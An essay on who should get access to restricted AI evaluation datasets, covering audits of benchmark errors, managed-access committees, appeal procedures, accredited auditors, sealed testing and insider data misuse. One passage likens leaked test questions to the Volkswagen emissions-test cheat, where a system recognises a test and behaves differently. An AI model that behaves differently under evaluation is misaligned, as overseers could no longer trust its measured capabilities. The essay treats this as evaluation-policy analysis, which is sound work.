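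Outside testing has grown since then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its "diverse engagement with external testing". OpenAI and Anthropic have also let outside assessors work inside their companies. This suggests that developers don't shut out everyone who might embarrass them.

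A developer can allow more testing and still control who does it. For example, people who join OpenAI's bio bounty under its non-disclosure agreement increase the number of outside testers but don't add to published criticism.

### What outsiders have found in published tests

Most evidence about test data itself comes from tests that anyone can download. It shows what readers find when they don't need approval, though it can't show whom a gatekeeper would have refused.

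MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, from law to virology. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 randomly chosen questions in each subject. The experts checked whether each question and its options were clear, then whether it had exactly one right answer, and finally whether the answer key matched that answer. They traced questions to their sources where they could. Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contained an error. In the virology sample, 57% of the questions had errors, and the answer key was wrong for roughly a third of the sample. Many of these were easy questions, which suggests that the errors were introduced when somebody copied the questions from a textbook.

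Errors on this scale can hide a model's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the full virology sample but 91% on the questions without errors. On those questions alone, one version of Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first. If a dangerous-capability test had a similarly bad answer key, a model could look much safer than it was.

Tests can also accept wrong answers. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) describes an earlier audit of SWE-Bench, a programming test, in which extra checks found incorrect code that the test had accepted as correct.

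There's no reason to expect SecureBio's virology test to be wrong as often as MMLU's virology section. Students helped collect MMLU's questions from free online sources, whereas experts wrote and reviewed SecureBio's. But experts can still write faulty questions, as a second example shows.

*Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions on many academic subjects. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built it at the Center for AI Safety, which also worked on the virology test, and the data company Scale AI. FutureHouse, a research laboratory that builds AI agents for science, noticed mistakes while trying its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. It then combined human review with AI analysis of the published literature and found that about 29% of those questions had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam"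 chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and weren't required to fully check its accuracy. Scale AI responded with its own checks and put the error rate at 18%.

A larger audit came from a competitor, the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include members of Alibaba's Qwen model team, reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question, several AI models attempted it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections for questions that looked repairable, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in an "uncertain" group.

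Zhai and colleagues passed a question only when they saw no serious ambiguity, and they put questions they couldn't settle in the uncertain group along with those that experts disagreed about, so the 73% figure isn't an error rate. Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Alibaba sells models and may benefit from a test that shows higher scores, but it published the corrections, so anyone who suspects bias can check each one.

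### Faults in the scoring

Sometimes a test has sound questions but flawed scoring. For *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity tests at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, using ten models. Cybersecurity tests are closer to dangerous-capability tests than general-knowledge tests are, though these eight mostly cover analysis and defence. The auditors rebuilt each test from its documentation and again from its released code, noted where the two versions differed, and then changed one setting at a time where they could.

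Researchers found 15 recurring faults in AI evaluations. In one test, the software cut off models' output at the first line break. A Qwen model that reasoned before answering was cut off before it reached an answer, so the software recorded nothing. Fixing this and related settings raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. No one could have found that fault from a published score and a sample question. An outsider would need the scoring code, which owners of restricted tests may also withhold.

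Partial release also limits an audit, because auditors can't find faults in questions they can't see. SecBench, one of the eight tests, reportedly has 47,910 questions, but its developers released only 3,000. Berriche and colleagues could score only the 661 English multiple-choice questions among these, about 1.4% of the reported total.

### What readers in Kenya and India noticed

Outsiders also object to what a test treats as a good answer. HealthBench is OpenAI's public test of health advice, which scores a model's replies against criteria that doctors wrote. Writing from Kenya, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argued in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that it relied on individual doctors' opinions rather than stronger clinical evidence, covered neglected tropical diseases thinly, and conflicted with some regional treatment guidelines. They proposed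 tying the scores to published guidelines and giving more weight to better evidence.

The Kenyan team ran no models and counted no errors, so its critique of HealthBench gives no error rate to compare with the others. The critique matters for the question of access because it required so little. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a survey of evaluation work that includes many African cases, reports that the team used only public documents and had no special access to a model or computing power. If OpenAI had restricted HealthBench, the team would have needed the company's permission to make even this criticism.

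Other researchers reached related conclusions. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) reports that HealthBench sometimes marked down answers from an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health because they referred to Indian laws or prices, while the criteria assumed American legal protections or costs in dollars. Local clinicians would have judged the answers safe and useful. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing medical test, also criticizes HealthBench for having no formal link between its criteria and the strength of the medical evidence.

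A later check partly supports OpenAI. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the 1,135 criteria in HealthBench Professional, a related test, with medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 (about 89%) had a supporting passage in the guidelines and only 28 contradicted them. This weakens the complaint that the criteria are mere opinion, at least for the professional version. It doesn't settle the regional complaint, since a criterion can match an authoritative guideline and still be wrong for a clinic that must follow a different one.

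### Would these auditors have got in?

Almost all of these auditors had institutional backing. Gema and colleagues worked mostly at universities, and one was at the UK Health Security Agency. Alibaba, FutureHouse and the Qatari institute are established organisations, and the Kenyan team worked with the technology company Qhala. A gatekeeper who asked only for a recognised institutional email address would probably have admitted most of them. The audits are therefore good evidence for letting outsiders read tests, but weaker evidence that an affiliation check would have kept these auditors out.

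Stricter rules would have made it harder for critics to get the data. A language-technology group or a Kenyan digital health team may lack the track record that SecureBio asks for. An owner worried about competitors could refuse Alibaba on commercial grounds, and export restrictions might give it another reason. FutureHouse would have had trouble with a form that asked for a research plan, because it hadn't set out to audit the exam and discovered the problem only after it had the questions.

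### Two replies from defenders of vetting

Defenders of vetting can reply, largely correctly, that most of the evidence of gatekeepers misusing their power concerns models, and that a test file is different. A developer can close a critical researcher's account at any time, but the owner of a test can't take back a downloaded file, so the researcher can still finish the critique and publish it if the agreement allows. But the owner can withhold the next version, so fear of losing access should matter most for tests that owners update often. None of the audits above shows an owner refusing a critic, because nobody had to apply for access.

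The other reply is that a few approved auditors might find the same errors without a public release. Checking 5,700 MMLU questions took only 14 experts, and an owner could hire that many under a confidentiality agreement. Scale AI's recheck also shows that a test's makers can find many errors once they look. For a test whose answers would really help an attacker, such a small team seems much better than posting the questions online.

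But an owner has to know that it needs auditors, and which ones. *Humanity's Last Exam* had already used expert reviewers when FutureHouse found the mistakes. An American test owner might hire 14 excellent doctors, none of whom notices an assumption about American law. It also matters that several groups checked the exam. FutureHouse's 29% and Scale AI's 18% differ enough that either figure alone would mislead a reader, and because the questions are public, a third party can investigate the difference.

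A test's owner could use software for part of the checking without showing the test to outsiders. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a tool that uses language models and fixed checks to look for faults in a test's specification, without running an AI agent on the tasks. The tool gives a confidence level for each possible fault, but experts still have to decide whether the fault is real.

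The Qatari audit shows why that step matters. Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key, and an automated checker searched for evidence on 998 of them. It confirmed an error in 238 cases, or 23.8%, and classed 653 as false alarms. SecureBio has found similar disagreements in its virology test. On these figures, either the models or the answer key could be wrong, so somebody who knows the subject has to read the question.

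*Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes five ways an audit can go wrong without any visible sign. For instance, an auditor's software may misread the models' answers, or load the options so that the correct one always appears in the same position. Proven auditors can make these mistakes too, so admitting only them, as defenders of vetting might propose, would not rule the mistakes out. If the test is public, another researcher can rerun the audit and find the fault. The owner of a restricted test would first have to approve a second auditor.

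## Proposed reforms: neutral committees, appeals and testing without handover

Reformers have proposed two ways to stop a test's owner from choosing its own auditors. One is to have an access committee, separate from the owner, decide on requests under written criteria. The other is to let outsiders run tests or queries on the material without receiving it. Remote testing can be open to many more people, but they can't read the questions, whereas a critic the committee approves can receive the whole file.

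Most of the examples involve material other than AI tests. A nonprofit already guards records of how DNA screening software failed, and the most detailed plan for appeals concerns data on dangerous viruses. One remote-testing project, run by the US standards agency NIST, does use AI evaluation data, and another used a model's training data.

### A committee for Microsoft's protein data

In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign proteins such as the poison ricin so that DNA companies' screening software missed them. Microsoft calls the work the Paraphrase Project because the AI changes a protein's sequence while trying to preserve its function. The team worked only on computers and made no proteins.

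According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the researchers spent ten months working confidentially with partners on the weakness and held back publication until companies had widely adopted a fix. On a Microsoft podcast, team member Bruce Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two, and that the authors then spent one and a half to two years working out what they could publish. Some experts they consulted wanted everything released so that people could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. The journal's peer reviewers then asked for some details the authors had withheld.

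The authors' answer was to have a third party hold the sensitive material and decide on requests for it indefinitely. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva, agreed to do this. The scheme works as follows:

1. The authors sorted the material by asking what an attacker could do with each item, and whether publishing it would save the attacker any work compared with using open-source tools. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that this let them publish a lot that they had left out of their 2024 preprint.
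2. They divided the rest into three tiers: the rewritten protein sequences, the same sequences with a record of whether the software had caught them, and the complete code.
3. An applicant gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request.
4. An approved applicant signs an agreement fitted to the material, which includes non-disclosure terms.
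5. IBBIS can declassify material once the risk subsides. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over.

The middle tier closely resembles evaluation data because it consists of test items and their scores. The scheme therefore applies to restricted AI tests better than most biosecurity examples do, at least where the owner is worried about hazard rather than contamination.

### How neutral the committee is

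Microsoft paid for the scheme with an endowment meant to fund storage and distribution permanently. This is a good way for an interested party to pay, because a committee that relied on a yearly grant from Microsoft might be more hesitant to admit someone who wanted to embarrass the company.

However, IBBIS has a stake of its own. Alexanian is listed as a contributor to Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project*, alongside employees of Microsoft and of the DNA suppliers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. Alexanian and Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, also co-wrote a follow-up paper with Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026).

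Suppose an applicant suspects the patches work less well than the study reported. If the applicant is right, an IBBIS employee will have to correct a published paper. That conflict of interest is milder than an AI company's when it decides who may study its own product, and people who worked on the study know best which details are dangerous. But people who didn't work on the study could easily make the decision instead. Microsoft's announcement doesn't name the committee's members or explain who appoints them, so an applicant can't tell from it whether they already do.

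Microsoft says the review ensures access for "only legitimate scientists conducting relevant research". Alexanian described the entry requirement more generously on the podcast, saying that an applicant should have a reason for wanting the data, and either an affiliation with a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. Alexanian said the team had tried to decide what would keep people out, and expected most applicants to be able to get in. The team took the idea from the customer checks at DNA companies, for which official guidance accepts an amateur's track record.

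The difference matters to applicants without an institution. Under Alexanian's version, the committee needs a reason to refuse, and retirement is a good explanation for having no employer, so the retired virologist should pass. Under Microsoft's version, applicants have to show that they belong. The freelance reporter is not a scientist, though the committee could choose to count an investigation into whether DNA screening works as relevant research. The student in Nairobi has a university, but whether it is "recognisable" depends on who is judging.

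IBBIS sends refused applicants a list of reasons and invites them to reply if they think the reasons are wrong. Applicants to AI companies' research programmes in 2024 often got much less, and some never heard that they had been rejected. But an IBBIS applicant's reply goes back to the organisation that refused them, and neither Microsoft's announcement nor Alexanian's account mentions a second decision-maker, a deadline or a public count of refusals. The same gaps could appear elsewhere, because IBBIS was already talking to other holders of hazardous data about using a similar process.

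The non-disclosure terms may be a bigger problem for a critic than the committee's review. A critic could pass the review, find that the study overstated its results, and then be barred from publishing the examples that prove it. An agreement could avoid this by listing exactly what must stay secret, such as the sequences themselves, and letting the recipient publish everything else.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

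More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on virus data, and someone would have to decide which data to restrict. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, and several of them published a four-page version in *Science* the same month. Their plan sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

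| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users under managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users with an accredited identity |
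| BDL-3 | What makes viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs | Users with approval for a particular use |
| BDL-4 | Which changes make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form | Users who pass screening in advance |

The plan covers only newly created data and would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. It describes its levels as preliminary. Its main evidence is that two biological models performed worse on viruses when their developers left viral data out of training. When some of the plan's authors trained one of these models, Evo 2, on viruses that infect humans, its predictions improved. Levels based on what a model could learn don't help much in grading test questions, but the plan's rules for making decisions apply better.

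Bloomfield and colleagues want a decision-maker that is "neither adversarial to scientists nor made up of their patrons". The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has often both funded research and overseen it, leaving much of the oversight to committees inside universities. Bloomfield and colleagues think such overseers are too close to scientists to regulate pathogen data. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write clear classification rules. A researcher would classify a dataset before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed date. The Board would review the most worrying experiments itself, and an independent body would hear appeals.

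People could appeal against two kinds of decision under this plan. A scientist might argue that a committee wrongly put a dataset at BDL-3 when it belongs at BDL-1. Or someone might accept that the data should be restricted but argue that they should have been given access. The plan calls for fast answers and a neutral appeal in both cases, partly because scientists have complained that NIH committees' access decisions can take months, seem arbitrary and are nearly impossible to appeal. But its detailed steps all concern classification, and they are meant for the researchers who produce data and the committees that review it. The plan includes no equivalent procedure for an outsider who is refused access. The appeals it describes are also against government decisions, and a nonprofit such as SecureBio isn't part of the government.

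For a critic of an AI test, the classification appeal might be the more valuable of the two. If it succeeds, everyone can read the questions, including the reporter, and nobody has to prove that they are a legitimate scientist. A critic of SecureBio's virology test could point out that SecureBio itself describes the techniques in it as standard. An outsider would struggle to argue about particular questions without seeing them, so the appeal body would need its own expert to read them. A classification appeal is no use where the owner restricts a test to prevent contamination or protect its commercial value, so a critic refused access in those cases needs a personal appeal.

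Speed matters in both cases. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Under the BDL plan, an expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. AI testing is also short on time; SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5 before its release. If a critic won an appeal after six months, the developer might already have replaced the model by the time the critic could examine the test used on it.

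### What a working appeal needs

Neither plan contains everything that a refused critic would need:

| Part of an appeal | IBBIS, as described by Microsoft and Alexanian | Biosecurity Data Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes | Not specified |
| Deadline | None mentioned | Guaranteed, but with no length set |
| Different decision-maker | None mentioned | Yes |
| Published refusal counts | None mentioned | Not specified |
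| Conflict-of-interest rule | None mentioned | Funders should not be the arbiters |

The hard case is a hostile but competent applicant. Suppose the retired virologist has spent a year writing articles that call a restricted virology test worthless and now asks for the questions in order to prove it, and the owner refuses.

A virologist refused access for "insufficient track record" learns almost nothing from the refusal. A useful refusal letter includes the unmet criterion and the evidence that would meet it. A data owner acting in bad faith can still give a plausible reason, such as doubts about where the virologist will keep the file, but the virologist can answer that doubt by buying an encrypted drive. If a security agency supplied the reason and wants it kept secret, the appeal panel should see it in full even if the applicant can't.

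A data owner who does not want to be seen refusing a well-known critic can leave the application unanswered. A deadline prevents this only if missing it has a consequence. Automatic approval would be reckless for hazardous material, so a better rule is to send any application unanswered by the deadline straight to the appeal panel.

The appeals panel should decide the case afresh rather than check only whether the data's owner followed the procedure, because a prejudiced reviewer can follow it perfectly. The panel can ask whether the owner would have admitted an equally qualified person who had praised the evaluation. Some hostility is relevant, though, and the panel should uphold the refusal if the applicant has threatened to post the questions online.

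Published counts would do little for the virologist, since one refusal can't show bias. They might reveal a pattern if the owner reports approvals, refusals and unanswered requests separately for academics, journalists and people with no institution. But the numbers will often be tiny, and if an owner gets a dozen such requests a year, a large difference between groups could easily be chance. The counts would still let anyone see if an owner had never admitted a journalist.

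The conflict-of-interest rule is probably the most important part for this applicant. The virologist has insulted the people who wrote the test, so none of them should decide the request or the appeal, and neither should anyone from the owner's main funder or from a company whose model has taken the test. The test's writers could still give written advice about which answers are dangerous, as long as the virologist can see it and respond. A strict rule might leave too few eligible people, because biosecurity is a small field with few funders. Five of the BDL paper's nine authors, for instance, disclose support that comes at least partly from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. An appeal panel might do better to recruit practising virologists and statisticians who don't work on biosecurity policy.

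None of this helps if the owner can ignore the panel's decisions. Unless a law requires the owner to follow them, the owner would have to promise to do so in advance, even if the panel decides to release only the safer questions. The promise should also cover the removal of access and disputes over what the recipient may publish, since the owner may object to a critic only after reading the first draft.

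A small nonprofit can't run all this for one test, but several owners could share a panel. EBRC (2026), an American engineering-biology consortium, proposes something similar for government-funded biological data. Its federated system would connect separate databases and replace their incompatible data use agreements with a single one. Independent researchers would benefit from having only one set of terms to read. But as with the shared blacklists in *Know Your Scientist*, one mistaken refusal could shut an applicant out of every participating database, so the appeal would matter more.

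Finding people to run an appeal panel may be difficult. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another commentary from the University of Virginia, warns that promotion committees reward academics for papers and open code but mostly don't credit them for releasing a tool under managed access, which also costs money to maintain for years. Academics would presumably get no more credit for serving on someone else's appeal panel.

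### Accredited auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving a new profession of independent auditors deep access to confidential information so that they can verify the safety and security claims of leading AI companies, much as accountants verify financial statements. The proposal mainly concerns models and company records, but auditors would also judge whether a company's tests measure what they are supposed to.

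One proposal for auditing AI companies defines four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the second, which the proposal recommends that leading companies adopt soon, auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's own statements. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or receive an AI-written summary of it.

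Several of the rules address problems with developer approval. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from AI companies. Standard terms would stop a company from shopping around for a sympathetic auditor, and auditors could choose their own measures. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards would oversee them and could withdraw their accreditation. It would be modelled on the board that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

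These reforms would make approved outsiders more independent, but they wouldn't let many more people in, because accreditation is itself a demanding kind of vetting. The virologist might get in as a subcontractor, since Brundage and colleagues expect auditing firms to bring in specialists. The reporter would get the public version of the audit, which could be a summary or a redacted report, while company boards and sometimes regulators read the full one. The proposal gives companies a structured chance to correct factual errors in an audit. Its main recommendations include no matching procedure for critics who are refused access. The supervisory board could take on those complaints, but Brundage and colleagues designed it to discipline auditors.

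The long author list includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate AI models and would be obvious candidates for accreditation. They know the work better than almost anyone, but they would benefit from a system that favours established evaluators.

### NIST's sealed tests

Remote testing avoids much of the argument about who should receive restricted test data, because the data isn't released. In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests AI models on data that their developers can't see. A data provider submits an original dataset that nobody else can access, with a task to perform on it, and receives measurements of how leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

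The first three tasks on NIST's AI evaluation platform involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reported that testing would begin in August 2026 and that participation was voluntary. NIST says anyone who can follow the participation agreement and rules can take part, and its announcement doesn't list institutional affiliation as a requirement.

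For some critics, submitting a test to NIST would be an improvement on asking an owner for questions. A critic who thinks existing tests overlook something could write a better one and, if NIST accepted the proposal, have the agency run it without giving the questions to the companies. The student in Nairobi, for example, could submit an unpublished set of genomics images and find out how leading models handled them.

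AITE doesn't help a critic who thinks someone else's test is bad, because it has no role for outsiders who want to read a provider's dataset and look for mistakes. A dataset qualifies only if others can't access it. A company that expects a poor score can also decline to submit its model. None of the initial tasks measures a dangerous capability, so it isn't yet clear that the approach works for the most sensitive tests.

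### Sending code to the data

A critic could examine a hidden dataset by sending the owner a program to run on it. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, have tried this with a language model's training data. According to OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs' training data*, they wanted to find out whether an outsider who couldn't read the data could tell if it contained information about certain biological agents.

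EleutherAI hosted more than 200,000 documents. Most were ordinary web pages, mixed with a non-public set from the UK's AI Safety Institute that contained a lot of sensitive biological information. The evaluator first received mock data with the same structure as the real documents but invented contents, then wrote a search program, tested it on the mock data and sent it to EleutherAI. EleutherAI could request changes or approve the program and run it. After checking the results, it gave the evaluator a summary without the documents.

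The program searched for three fairly harmless agents as stand-ins for dangerous ones, giving weight to words that were frequent in a document but rare in the collection. For the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, 79% of the documents it returned were relevant, and it found 79% of all the relevant documents. For RSV, a common respiratory virus, only 11% of the results were relevant, and it missed 40% of the relevant documents. For influenza, the figures were 21% and 43%. These results were still enough to establish that the material was there, which was the demonstration's only aim.

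The errors matter more for someone auditing a test. An evaluator who sees only a summary can't tell that nine results in ten are wrong. EleutherAI recommends that evaluators measure how well a method works before sending it, because measuring this on data they can't see is very hard. A more basic problem, which the demonstration left for later work, is that the evaluator could not verify that the owner had run the program as written or on the promised data. That hardly mattered between collaborators, but a hostile critic and a defensive owner would have little reason to trust each other.

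A program run on the test data could still catch several known kinds of fault. It could count duplicate questions, check whether the right answer appears in the same position too often, find replies that the scoring software cut off too early, and search the web for copies of the questions. The owner would still act as a gatekeeper, but it would be judging a program rather than a person, and rejecting thirty lines of code that count duplicates is harder to justify than rejecting an applicant with an "insufficient track record".

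### The mutual privacy problem

Remote testing gets more complicated when both sides have secrets. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, consider a model owner (M) and an outside evaluator (E). Each has information it wants to hide (P) and requires information from the other (R). There is a privacy problem if the evaluator requires something the owner wants to hide (P<sub>M</sub> ∩ R<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅). The problem is mutual if the owner also requires something the evaluator wants to hide (P<sub>E</sub> ∩ R<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅).

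An evaluator may need a version of a model without safeguards, which the company is reluctant to share. The company may want to watch the testing to make sure the evaluator stays within agreed limits, which would let it see the questions. Even without special monitoring, a company can record whatever people send to a model on its servers. Some companies promise certain customers that they keep no records, but an evaluator may be unable to check this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, therefore ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld their fully private set.

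The owner of a restricted test can vet every applicant carefully and still expose the questions when an approved critic runs them on a commercial model. The model's developer, which has the strongest reason to want a high score, may then get a copy. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and changed how the engine behaved.

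They find that most proposals protect only the model's owner. In one, the owner has to read and approve all the evaluator's code, as EleutherAI did. Cryptographic proofs can show that an audit ran correctly, but the versions they reviewed let the owner see the whole audit. A trial with secure enclaves (sealed areas on a computer chip) came closer to protecting both sides, but it could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

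A trusted intermediary needs no new technology. It would see everything and tell each side only what that side needed to know, which is close to what NIST does in AITE. Companies would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to believe the intermediary was unbiased.

The paper doesn't address a slightly different problem that critics face when they want to examine somebody else's test. The critic needs to learn about the questions, but the test's owner wants to see the critic's code, which may reveal what the critic is working on. If a reporter sends a program that counts answers relying on American law, the owner can guess what the article will be about and prepare a response before publication. An intermediary could check that the code is safe without passing it to the owner.

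Bucknall and colleagues also consider the objection that evaluations should be public so that outsiders can check their quality. They find it compelling and suggest either accrediting evaluators or keeping only the most sensitive evaluations private. Accreditation would again raise the question of who gets approved, so an independent critic would gain more from the second option.

### Judging questions that nobody may take away

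No program can yet replace an expert who reads the questions. The people in Kenya and India who complained about HealthBench couldn't have written a program to search for an assumption they hadn't yet noticed.

A critic could read the questions in a controlled setting without taking a copy. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments for the most sensitive pathogen data. These are secure computer systems in which approved users analyse data but can remove only results that somebody has checked. OpenSAFELY, for example, works this way with health records in England. The systems are expensive when users need to train AI models, but reading a few hundred questions requires only a locked-down computer and perhaps a supervisor. The operator would still vet users, though it could accept people whom an owner would never trust with the file. A reader could memorise a question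 or two, which would do little damage if the concern was contamination but would matter if a single answer could help an attacker.

Owners could also release a small sample. EleutherAI suggests giving evaluators some of the underlying documents so that they can see what a search got wrong. Test owners could do the same with questions. If a tenth of the 322 questions in the virology test were faulty, a random sample of 30 would include at least one faulty question about 96% of the time. The critic would still have to recognise the fault, and 30 questions would give only a rough idea of the error rate. Someone other than the owner should draw the sample, because the owner could choose the 30 questions it was most sure about.

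## How well affiliation separates safe applicants from unsafe ones

Supervised reading rooms and independently drawn samples require money and staff time from the data's owner. They are worth it only if a simple affiliation check turns away many safe applicants, which depends on how well a job at a recognised institution predicts good behaviour. Made-up numbers are the easiest way to see which factors matter, and evidence from other fields can then suggest which numbers are realistic.

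### An invented example with 1,000 applicants

In this example, 1,000 people apply for a restricted test and ten of them mean harm. The gatekeeper checks each applicant's affiliation. The last column of the table adds a supervised route for people who fail this check. The gatekeeper verifies their identity, speaks to their referees and lets them read the questions in a supervised room. All the figures are invented.

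| Applicants | Number | Pass the affiliation check | Fail it | Admitted once the supervised route is added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with an institution | 800 | 760 (95%) | 40 | 760 |
| Honest, without one | 190 | 38 (20%) | 152 | 152 (38 + 114) |
| Ill-intentioned | 10 | 3 (30%) | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 801 | 199 | 916 |

The owner could truthfully report that the check alone stopped 70% of the attackers. A critic would also be right to say that 192 of the 199 refusals went to honest applicants, and that an honest applicant had an 80% chance of refusal without an institution and a 5% chance with one.

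The supervised route admits 114 more honest people and one more attacker. Let *b* be the benefit from one honest reader and *h* the expected harm from one attacker. Leaving aside running costs, the supervised route is worthwhile if 114*b* > *h*. Dropping all checks would admit a further 78 honest people and 6 attackers, which is better only if 78*b* > 6*h*, or *h* < 13*b*. The affiliation check alone admits 798 honest people and 3 attackers, so if *h* is more than 266*b*, the owner should share with nobody.

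| Harm from one attacker, compared with the benefit from one honest reader | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 13 times | Admit everyone |
| 13 to 114 times | Affiliation check plus supervised route |
| 114 to 266 times | Affiliation check alone |
| More than 266 times | Share with nobody |

So the affiliation check alone is the best policy only when the material is too dangerous to show a vetted stranger in a supervised room but safe enough to send to 801 people, three of whom are attackers. That range shrinks further if supervision works, because a reader who leaves without a copy can do less damage. If supervision halves the harm, the range starts at 228 instead of 114. Nobody can put precise values on *b* and *h*, but questions about standard laboratory methods probably belong near the top of the table and the private WMDP questions near the bottom.

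The risk of contamination has to be calculated separately, because careless people cause it. If one recipient in a hundred uploads the file by mistake, about eight of the 798 honest people who passed the affiliation check will leak it. The 114 supervised readers can't make this mistake because they don't have a copy of the file.

The estimated benefit of the check depends heavily on the assumption that only 30% of attackers pass it. If attackers passed as often as honest university staff do, the owner would refuse 192 honest people and usually stop one attacker or none. It would therefore be useful to know how often people who misused material in real cases had good credentials.

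### Insiders who passed the checks

The most serious case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, carried out the attacks alone, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors brought charges, so no court tested the case. In *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011), the National Academies reported a scientific committee's finding that the genetic evidence was consistent with the FBI's account but could not by itself establish where the spores came from.

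If the FBI was right about Ivins, years of screening had failed. A court-ordered panel concluded that Ivins's psychiatric history would have ruled out the security clearance needed to work with anthrax, according to CBS News' *Panel*. Ivins left that history off annual medical forms but named a former psychiatrist, whom background investigators never interviewed. Many colleagues who saw Ivins deteriorate in the final months at the laboratory did not report it. This casts doubt on the premise that an institution knows its own people, since the Army could find out far more about Ivins than a university usually knows about a researcher who requests a test file.

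Misuse of research data is a closer comparison, because people can copy a dataset just as they can copy a test. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives children's genetic data and brain scans only to tenure-track professors and senior scientists whose institutions authorise the request. *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for 'Race Science'* (McIntire, 2026) reported that Bryan Pesta, then a management professor at Cleveland State University, obtained such data and shared the work with ineligible collaborators. Pesta's application described a study of sex differences in brain size, a topic one collaborator had called "a sneaky way" to get data for research on race and intelligence. Pesta denies misleading the NIH. In 2019 the agency ordered Pesta to stop using the data. About a year later, while still investigating, it approved a request for a second dataset. In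 2024 an unidentified researcher in China obtained that second dataset by faking an affiliation with an American university.

In April 2026 vendors listed health data from UK Biobank, a British research charity, on a Chinese shopping site. One listing covered 500,000 people (Hallam 2026, in *UK*). The charity had made the data available to researchers at three academic institutions, according to UK Biobank's *A message to our participants*. Someone had taken the data off the charity's restricted cloud platform in breach of the researchers' contract, according to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026). Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, stress that accredited institutions had obtained the data legitimately. They want an accreditation scheme for the secure computer systems themselves. An evaluation data owner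 that relied on supervised viewing would need the same assurance about its reading room.

These cases are weaker evidence than they seem. Only insiders could get anthrax or NIH data through official channels, so it isn't surprising that insiders misused them, and nobody records the attackers who gave up because they had no institution. Known lapses are also rare. McIntire counted at least 63 at the NIH since 2007, compared with more than 92,000 approved requests, or about one for every 1,460. That count includes improper releases and weak security as well as deliberate misuse, and a federal watchdog has warned that the NIH may be missing violations.

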